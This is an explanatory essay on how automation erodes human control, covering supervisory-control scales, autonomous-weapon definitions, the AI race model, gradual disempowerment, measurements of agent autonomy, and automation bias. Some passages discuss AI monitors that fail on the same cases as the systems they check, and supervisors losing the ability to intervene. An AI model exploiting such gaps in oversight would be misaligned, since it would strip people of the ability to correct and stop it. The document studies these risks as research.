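# Loss of human control over automated systems and the path to autonomous weapons

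## What automation, autonomy and human control mean

Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person used to do. Thermostats, autopilots, credit scoring and missile defence all involve it. As automation has spread, many writers have predicted that people will have less and less control over their machines. They have also predicted that automation left unmanaged will end in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human control here means people's ability to understand what a system is doing, to change or stop it in time, and to make it serve their aims.

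The prediction combines three separate claims. The first is that human control declines as automation grows. The second is that unmanaged automation produces autonomous weapons. The third is about recovery, which means noticing that a system works badly, stopping or limiting it, and changing it so that the fault does not return. Pessimists say that people will fail at this, while optimists say that they will mostly manage.

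Each claim can be true without the others. People could lose control of trading software and hospital scheduling even if governments banned autonomous weapons and enforced the ban. Armies could gradually adopt autonomous weapons through upgrades that nobody examined, even as control over other machines improved. And people might correct a runaway weapon within a week, yet tolerate for decades a bad payroll system that they could switch off at any time. Evidence for one claim therefore has to be checked again before anyone uses it to support another.

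### Automation and autonomy

Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its actions in situations that nobody specified in advance. It comes in degrees, and a machine can have it in one function but not another. In the late 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology programmed a mechanical arm, and one sample routine took a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm turned it again. The arm had slight autonomy because the routine didn't specify the number of turns, but a programmer had written both branches in advance. If the thread had been stripped, the arm would presumably have kept turning until the operator pressed the stop button.

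In debates about weapons, "autonomous" has a less demanding meaning. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, treats "automated" and "autonomous" weapons as interchangeable for legal purposes. Most existing weapons that pick their own targets follow simple fixed rules. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, which circles over an area, looks for a target and destroys it by crashing into it. The Harpy targets radars, which it can detect by their signals, so it needs very little intelligence. It is autonomous because no person chooses the particular radar it attacks. A forecast about autonomous weapons can therefore come true without intelligent machines.

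### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were already trying to measure how much a machine does for its operator in the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They focused on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine and monitors it instead of operating it directly. The supervisor plans the task, programs the computer, monitors the result, intervenes when something goes wrong and learns from the experience. Sheridan and Verplank defined a scale of ten levels for how much of the job remains with the person.

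| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a finished instruction | Does the whole job up to that point |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps with the options and suggests one | May ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
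| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports afterwards | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and selects what to report | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job and whether to report it | Has no assured part |

From level 7 upwards, the computer does everything, and the person knows less about what it does at each higher level. The scale therefore tracks two parts of human control, the power to intervene and the ability to understand, which need not decline together.

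Armies and engineers adopted the scale widely. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) collects the later objections: researchers had done little to validate the scale, it left out moral responsibility, and it was poorly suited to systems whose level changes during an operation. It also gives a whole system one number, although most systems do several different things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can then choose a level for each stage.

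A battery that protects an air base from missiles can be automated to a different level at each stage. To gather information, its radar sweeps the sky and follows every object it detects, far faster than a crew could by hand. In the analysis stage, its computers estimate each object's speed and path and label it as an aircraft, a missile or something harmless. The decision stage determines whether to fire, at which object and with which interceptor. In the action stage, the launcher fires and the interceptor steers itself to the target. In a manual mode, the crew makes the decision, so that stage is at level 4 or 5 while the others are much higher. If the crew switches the battery to automatic, the decision moves to level 6 and the other stages work as before. A soldier who spots a tank through binoculars and fires a homing missile at it combines manual sensing and a manual decision with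 automatic steering.

The four stages complicate the claim that control declines, because people can keep the decision and still lose control over much of the information behind it. Counting the decisions that humans formally make would miss this loss. A crew that decides by hand whether to fire still relies on radar and software to show what it might fire at. If the software has labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, even the most careful decision starts from an error. The American Patriot air defence system has a history of firing on friendly forces and displaying "ghost targets" that do not exist, which Tsamados and colleagues link partly to a poor understanding of what human supervisors can do.

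### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually reduce the ten levels to three. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as at level 5. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it, as at level 6. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the action has started. Moving from "in" to "on" reverses the effect of inattention, because a battery whose operator falls asleep holds its fire in the first case and shoots in the second.

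A human on the loop can supervise a system only to the extent that they can actually intervene. According to the ICRC, the operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a radio link or physical controls. A crew lacks awareness if it sees a symbol on a screen but cannot tell what it stands for. Even if it understands the symbol perfectly, it may lack time if impact is four seconds away. An operator whose drone has flown into radio jamming may know, with a full minute to spare, that it is heading for the wrong vehicle, but have no way to turn it back. If any one of the three conditions is missing, the human is out of the loop in practice, whatever their role on paper. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 already included the time requirement, since the warning has to come in plenty of time.

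The ICRC regards it as an absolute minimum that humans can supervise a system, intervene in its operation and deactivate it, but warns that even this does not solve every problem. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong.

The same weapon can fit more than one label. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Its American manufacturer, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop. Switching between the two may require only a change in the drone's settings or in the orders of the unit that flies it. A count of autonomous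 weapons based on their hardware will therefore differ from one based on how armies use them.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The American definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update in 2026. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the omission, though the glossary still defines an operator as a person. The directive counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, in a subclass called operator-supervised. A weapon belongs to this subclass if it is designed to let operators halt an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. The Red Cross conditions concern what the operator can do during an actual attack,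 so a drone whose link an enemy has jammed still counts as operator-supervised under the directive but doesn't meet those conditions.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention, where "select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them. The user does not know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. The two definitions agree on most cases. Under both, a Harpy is autonomous and a remotely piloted drone whose pilot picks every target is not.

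The two definitions give different results for homing missiles that find their target only after launch. Suppose a ship fires one at a flotilla beyond the horizon. The missile flies to the area, switches on its seeker and homes in on one of the vessels it detects. The Department of Defense classes this as a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flotilla but not a general type of ship. The operator's side must also follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. Under the Red Cross definition, the same missile looks autonomous because it detects the ships and makes the final selection itself, and the person who fired it does not know which ship it will hit.

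The American reading has some merit. A human chose that flotilla, at that place, for a reason, and which of its ships the missile strikes may matter little, legally or morally. But the argument depends on the group staying together and on nobody else sailing into the area. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. If they do, the human's choice determines less and less of what happens, and a semi-autonomous weapon has in effect become autonomous during its flight, without any change to its software.

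The definitions also differ on mines. The American directive does not cover them, although a mine that explodes when it senses a person or vehicle seems to fit the Red Cross wording well. How a weapon is classified has practical consequences, since the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review that most new autonomous weapons must pass. The choice of definition also affects the prediction, because under the broader Red Cross wording autonomous weapons are older and more common, and the question becomes how far they will spread beyond the settings in which armies already accept them.

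### Control over seconds, hours and years

People control weapons on timescales from seconds to years. An operator at a console approves, overrides or breaks off a shot within seconds. A commander decides over hours whether to use the weapon at all, and if so where, against what kinds of target, for how long and in which mode. Institutions such as legislatures, ministries, courts and manufacturers decide over years which weapons to build, how to test them, what the law forbids and what to change after an accident. Tsamados and colleagues similarly classify human oversight by whether it comes before, during or after a system's use, and by whether it is technical, organisational or a matter of governance.

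Human control can decrease on one of these timescales and stay the same on another. When a crew switches its battery to automatic, the operator gives up most of the decision to fire. The commander may give up much less, having allowed the automatic mode only for one night, over one base, against objects flying at missile speed. The ICRC found in 2019 that armies set similar limits, using autonomous weapons mainly to defend ships, bases and territory, aiming them at objects and vehicles, and mostly switching on the autonomous modes for short periods. Institutions can also keep some control. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, the Department of Defense requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

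American policy relies on human judgement exercised over the longer timescales. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the required "human judgment over the use of force" concerns how, when, where and why people employ a weapon, and does not oblige them to keep a human in the loop. Defenders of this approach can fairly say that a commander with four hours can exercise much more judgement than an operator with four seconds ever did.

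A commander approves an attack based on a situation that will have changed by the time the attack happens. An officer who sends a loitering munition to hunt for radars in one valley for one hour has set real limits on it, but has also approved an attack on any radar in that valley, including one that the enemy moves next to a hospital half an hour later. Only an operator with a working link to the munition and enough time could call off that attack. Without such an operator, any correction has to come from institutions, which will act too late to protect the hospital.

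## Why people hand more decisions to machines over time

A commander who lets an air defence battery fire automatically for one night can take the decision back in the morning. A prediction that human control will decline therefore means that people will hand over more decisions than they take back, across many kinds of machine and over many years. The main explanations are that machines act faster than people can judge their actions, that one person can monitor only so many machines, that stopping to check gives competitors an advantage, and that organisations come to depend on what they have automated.

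### Speed: Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) conceded to his opponents that perhaps people can always work out eventually why a machine did what it did. But if that takes longer than the machine needs to finish its task, their criticism comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work.

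The argument depends on feedback. A person steering anything compares the result with the aim and corrects the course, so the power to intervene is useless without timely information. Wiener compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because no signals arrive about the position of the limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner is ruined because the bottles pile up faster than the news about them arrives, even though nothing in the factory happens in a split second.

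Wiener thought machines that learn made the problem worse. An IBM program for playing checkers (draughts) could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines could not fully control them. He expected armies to use learning machines in nuclear war. Armies could not train the machines on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the scoring of those games differed from the country's actual goals, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive.

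Arthur Samuel, the programmer who lost to the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages in which he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, malfunctions aside, only what someone put into a machine comes out of it, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer specified. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and added that computers had done a great deal of good in the meantime.

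Samuel was right that his program had no purposes of its own, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having purposes. The bottle factory in Wiener's example does exactly what its owner asked. A programmer can write every rule and still fail to foresee what the rules will lead to, as Samuel's losses to his own checkers program showed. Samuel's stronger argument is that two decades of computing had passed without the disasters Wiener feared. That record suggests such disasters are rare, but it doesn't show that they can't happen in the way Wiener described.

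A machine that was too fast to supervise in 1960 is no harder to supervise today, so people lose control over time only if they put such machines in charge of more things. Wiener blamed human habits for this, describing the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report.

### Hancock's forecast and its critics

Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies how people work with machines, complained in *Automation* (2014) that designers mostly ask whether they can automate a task, when they should ask whether they ought to. In *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), he argued that contact between autonomous systems and human controllers was becoming steadily rarer and more remote, perhaps inevitably. He called on designers to build in constraints that favour people, but admitted that he did not expect society to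 listen.

Hancock went further in *Avoiding adverse autonomous agent actions* (2021), which predicted that machines would become truly independent agents and drew several published replies. In *The Intentions of Washing Machines*, Harper attacked the claim that machines that learn will eventually become self-aware. He defined self-awareness as having intentions and being able to disown them, so a self-aware washing machine could refuse to do the washing. Harper knew of no research in Hancock's field showing that learning leads to self-awareness. He added that AI products succeed because they stick to particular tasks, as search engines do.

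This is a good objection to the prediction that machines will become self-aware, but people's contact with the decisions machines make can shrink even if they never do. The Harpy drone doesn't need self-awareness to attack a radar that its operator never chose. Harper's point about particular tasks is also outdated, because a single general-purpose model now writes software, translates and proves theorems.

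In *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021), Kieslich agreed with Hancock that the growth of AI is unstoppable, but stressed that public opinion affects how societies introduce it. People may expect too much of autonomous machines or fear them too much. To support the forecast, Hancock would therefore need to explain why enthusiasm or indifference should continue to outweigh fear.

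### How many machines one person can supervise

One reason is that a person can supervise only so many machines at once. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a measure of this number called fan-out. It depends on how long a machine can work acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how long a person then needs to set it up to work alone again (interaction time).

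machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly its search pattern for 4 minutes before it needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. In those 4 minutes, the operator can attend to eight other drones for 30 seconds each, so one person can manage nine drones.

With a tenth drone, the round takes five minutes and every drone waits half a minute. If the machines can pause while they wait, as warehouse robots can, the tenth adds no output. Each of nine robots works for 4 minutes in every 4.5, and each of ten works for 4 minutes in every 5, so either fleet does as much as eight robots that never stop. Drones in flight cannot simply pause, so in every round each would go unattended for half a minute longer than anyone had judged safe.

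The operator could make room for the tenth drone by cutting each check from 30 seconds to about 27, but twenty drones would require checks of under 13 seconds. Engineers could instead make room for the tenth drone by letting the drones settle more questions themselves, raising the neglect time to four and a half minutes. A manager will usually prefer this because it keeps the whole fleet working without rushing the operator. Decisions can therefore pass to machines merely because someone wanted a larger fleet.

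The formula overestimates how many machines one operator can handle, because it assumes that machines need help one at a time and that a person can switch between them instantly. If the operator needs an extra ten seconds to work out what each drone has been doing, the limit falls from nine drones to seven. The formula also leaves out the complacency and loss of skill that come with long monitoring.

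Managers might also try to get around the limit by having a second machine check the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this can catch fewer errors than expected. Suppose one program makes an error in 10% of cases and a checking program typically misses 10% of errors. If the two fail independently, 1% of cases end in an undetected error. But programs trained on the same data may tend to fail on the same cases. If the checker misses 50% of the first program's errors, the rate of undetected errors rises to 5%. In Ghanem's formula, this rate equals the product of the two programs' average failure rates plus their covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. Studies of pairs of AI models have found such correlated errors, but Ghanem presents the idea that models which write, defend and test software all fail together as a hypothesis.

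### Competition: the race model

A cautious manager could still stop at nine machines, unless a competitor runs twelve. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this competitive pressure as a race to build the first powerful AI. The same logic applies, with some changes, to other contests in which precautions slow the competitors down.

Each team in the game has a random capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's level of precaution, so a winner at 0.4 has a 60% chance of disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind losing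 to a rival, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both known to everyone, and an enmity of 0.5. If both took complete precautions, the stronger team would win safely and get a payoff of 1, while the weaker team would get 0.5. But the weaker team could then lower its precautions to just under 0.8, win the race and expect almost 0.8 instead. To remove this temptation, the stronger team must lower its own precautions. If it chooses a level *s*, the weaker team expects 0.5*s* from losing and at most *s* − 0.2 from overtaking, because its capability is 0.2 lower. These expected payoffs are equal when *s* is 0.4.

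In the safest equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing only its own choice, the stronger team therefore chooses a precaution level of 0.4 and the weaker one 0.2. The stronger team wins if ties go to it, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The teams' expected payoffs are 0.4 and 0.2, far less than if both had taken complete precautions. In general, the highest level the leader can choose in equilibrium is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the same leader could have taken every precaution if the enmity had been only 0.2.

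Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also increases as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

This result follows from several assumptions: there is a single prize, precautions always slow a team down, a disaster harms everyone equally, and each team would rather win than see a rival win. The teams also can't make binding promises, and nobody can enforce a minimum standard. A regulator who could hold both teams to complete precautions would make both better off. Ordinary business often differs from the model in other ways too. Several firms can share a market, and an airline whose planes crash loses customers to safer airlines, so checking can be an advantage. Rival armies are closer to the model because nobody can force them to keep an agreement, although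 they also have good reason to avoid weapons that hit their own side.

### Dependence and gradual disempowerment

Competition explains why people hand decisions to machines, but not why they fail to take them back once the competition ends. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that relying on AI leads people to rely on it more. AI systems start by writing emails, go on to run projects and departments, and eventually manage supply chains too large for anyone to follow. At each stage, business speeds up until only more AI can keep pace. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. An army that removed its AI would be outmatched. People give up authority without deciding to, because they take each step just to save some time or money.

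The power grid suggests that people can depend on a system and still control it. No modern country can do without electricity, yet engineers, regulators and voters still decide how to generate it, what it costs and which power stations to close. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise holds that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. The loss is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

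Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to expect that such means would disappear. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. They consider the second reason easy to overlook. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms have to pay workers and satisfy customers. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would no longer reach households. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

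Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to use one system to repair another. People might vote for laws that protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on influencing both laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but have less and less say in where the economy goes. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities. Neither outcome requires a sudden leap in technology or a machine that disobeys. People might be able to understand and stop each individual system but still be unable to make the systems together serve their aims.

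Much of this argument depends on the premise that AI can replace human labour almost everywhere. If some essential jobs still required people, employers and governments would depend on those workers, which would give them bargaining power. Humans could also begin to lose control while they are still working. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants will outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the assistants distort what their users value, important work could drift away from human values even while people still hold the jobs.

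Kulveit's critics object that the scenario leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that all of its feedback loops make matters worse. In reality, people who feel threatened form movements, demand laws and sometimes refuse to go along. Jedlička cites Roland, a critic of technological determinism, who says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

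Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that pressure in one system spreads to the others. The dispute is therefore about how strong the resistance would be, which neither side has measured. Resistance may also come late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military systems may decrease too subtly for anyone to detect before humans have given up their authority. It also notes that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which makes it hard to track.

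### Measuring what people hand over

Researchers can measure how long machines work alone and how closely people watch them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the AI company Anthropic studied how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. Half of the agent's turns, or stretches of work before it stopped, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that users' trust was growing as well as the agent's ability.

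New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. In effect, they had moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These figures are encouraging for anyone who fears that experience makes users inattentive, but they come from programmers, who can test the results and usually undo them, and they predate the models of late 2026.

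METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how much work people could hand over to them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and found that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figure doesn't measure how long a model runs unattended, since it may finish a day's human work much sooner. People also still need to check the work, because a model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Even so, the pressure to delegate is growing quickly, because a supervisor who insists on approving every step gives up more of the benefit each time the horizon doubles.

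The number of people needed to run each uncrewed vehicle depends heavily on who is counted. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021), in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, cite an estimate that it takes 168 people to keep one "unmanned" Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, while the *New York Times* reported that it employed about 1.5 operations workers per car. Its rival Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars per assistant. Each assistant seems to be covering more cars, as the fan-out formula would predict for cars that need help less often. But the companies may not define the job in the same way, and Waymo's assistants respond to the cars' requests for help instead of driving them.

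A system can work unattended for longer without people losing control of it. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems had to find and repair flaws in software without any human help. According to Ghanem, they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. People still chose the software, wrote the rules and judged the patches. Ghanem argues that people should keep three functions even when machines are highly autonomous: deciding what a system is supposed to do, answering for the results, and stopping it as a last resort.

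According to Ghanem, how much freedom a machine can safely have depends on how serious and reversible its actions are, how quickly someone must act, whether anyone can verify the result, and whether an adversary is trying to exploit it. Ghanem does not include how long the machine runs. An agent that spends all night changing a copy of a program leaves its owners in control if they can reject the changes in the morning, while an agent with one minute's access to a live payment system may not. Still, a longer run leaves more to inspect. If ten agents each deliver a night's work at the same time, their supervisor faces the fan-out problem again and may approve work that nobody has read.

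### Where the human work goes

In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology, argued that machines move human work rather than eliminate it. The pilot of a deep-sea submersible, for example, moves to a control booth on the surface. As Tennant and Stilgoe describe his view, full autonomy is a myth, just "human action removed in time". Their interviews with about 50 developers, researchers and others concerned with self-driving cars support him. One interviewee explained that the cars record data but never learn from it themselves, because the learning happens in central systems that serve the whole fleet. Most companies also relied on detailed maps made in advance, and on safety drivers during tests.

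Mindell is right that counting empty driving seats exaggerates the decline in human control, since people still make decisions elsewhere. But those people may not be able to do what the driver did. An engineer who wrote a braking rule last year cannot apply the brakes today, and this gap between a person's decision and its effect is close to what worried Wiener. Control also passes to different people. When a company's engineers decide how thousands of cars will behave, humans keep a great deal of control, but the passengers lose most of theirs.

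Automation can also give people more to decide. Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, studied three projects through interviews, focus groups and workshops. At airports, strict procedures left controllers little freedom, and a choice that made sense for one controller could force worse choices on colleagues later in the process. The project's researchers wanted software to settle small scheduling matters so that controllers could plan across several locations. Emergency managers wanted a system that would fetch the relevant plans and checklists automatically, as long as they could stop it. In the third project, software would detect how a crowd was moving during an evacuation so that staff could use this information to guide people.

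Only 24 people took part, most of them from the projects, and they mainly described what they hoped automation would do. But one also mentioned that a venue wanting to cut costs could use the same software to make each employee watch five times as many cameras. Management decides whether staff can use the attention the software frees to think or have to watch more screens.

Good design can make the better outcome more likely. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose framework appears in HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that high automation and high human control are compatible. A camera that focuses by itself still lets the photographer choose the picture. Følstad and colleagues also cite research in which automation that only gathered and analysed information usually improved routine work without making people worse at handling failures. That finding does not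 hold when the machine also makes the decision.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, METR's doubling time is a poor guide to how fast hospitals, courts and ministries will hand decisions to machines, and there is time for the institutional reforms they recommend.

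However, slow institutions can delay corrections as easily as adoption. A ministry that needs five years to approve a system may need another five to withdraw it. The race model also suggests that patience is not enough where rivals compete, because a cautious organisation acting alone may lose to a less cautious one. A regulator that can bind every competitor removes the reward for cutting human checks.

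## How supervisors lose the ability to step in

A regulator can order companies to keep human checks, but a check is useful only if the person doing it can still find and correct errors. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation erodes this ability. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants. Their designers saw operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them, but still left them every task that nobody could think how to automate, including taking over when the machine failed.

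The better an automated system works, the less often its operator has to take over, and the less practice the operator gets. Taking over also requires more skill than routine control, because it usually happens when something out of the ordinary has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow a fast computer's reasoning as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is a strange standard for assessing them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring impossible, which is too strong for work that is easier to check than to do. For example, a clerk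 who could not draw up a timetable for 2,000 pupils can still see when one puts two classes in the same room at the same time.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less often because it has usually been right. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

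Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had shown this in a 1993 experiment. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, some of which it missed. The volunteers caught only 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but 82% when it kept switching between high and low. The problem disappeared when they only had to watch the engine.

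Someone who misses a fault is not necessarily careless, because a person with three tasks has to neglect something and may sensibly choose the task that seems to need the least attention. Researchers therefore also record what people look at. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured how much of the relevant information 24 people consulted before accepting a computer's diagnosis of a fault in a simulated plant. The participants typically consulted too little to verify the diagnosis, although not all of them later followed a wrong one.

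### Automation bias

Complacency affects how often people check a machine, while automation bias affects what they do with its advice. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A nurse who overlooks a dangerous prescription because the software raised no alert makes an error of omission, and one who gives the wrong dose because the software recommended it makes an error of commission.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile, with some of its features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave a suggestion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either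 extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

The estimated chance that people would switch after AI advice rose from 20% for those with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Background here is a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

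Switching can be reasonable. Even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit and hid nothing, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has passed extensive tests. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI without showing whether they rely on it too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets took the same test and changed 14% of their answers after receiving advice, while the public changed 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but the public hardly distinguished between them. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's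 advice against a guide, the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets' trust better calibrated, though they admit they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets needed advice less, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and AI had become much more familiar by then.

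These signs that bias shrinks with expertise conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's review, which found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. The review concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But the two bodies of work measured different things. Knowing about AI is not the same as being good at the supervised job, and the cadets made one decision at a time in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Little can be inferred from their results about an officer five hours into a night watch who is also answering the radio.

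### Loss of awareness

A supervisor who spots a problem may still know too little about the situation to act. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took over, they knew the readings and had formed predictions and plans. An operator who suddenly has to replace a computer has had no time to prepare this way.

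In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the crew's understanding of the situation and that of the automated systems.

To measure awareness, researchers can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask participants what was going on. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, using rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance when the machine worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), though of the eleven studies that measured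 it, only five found a loss, while four found no effect and two found an improvement. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes similarly mixed findings about drivers of partly automated cars.

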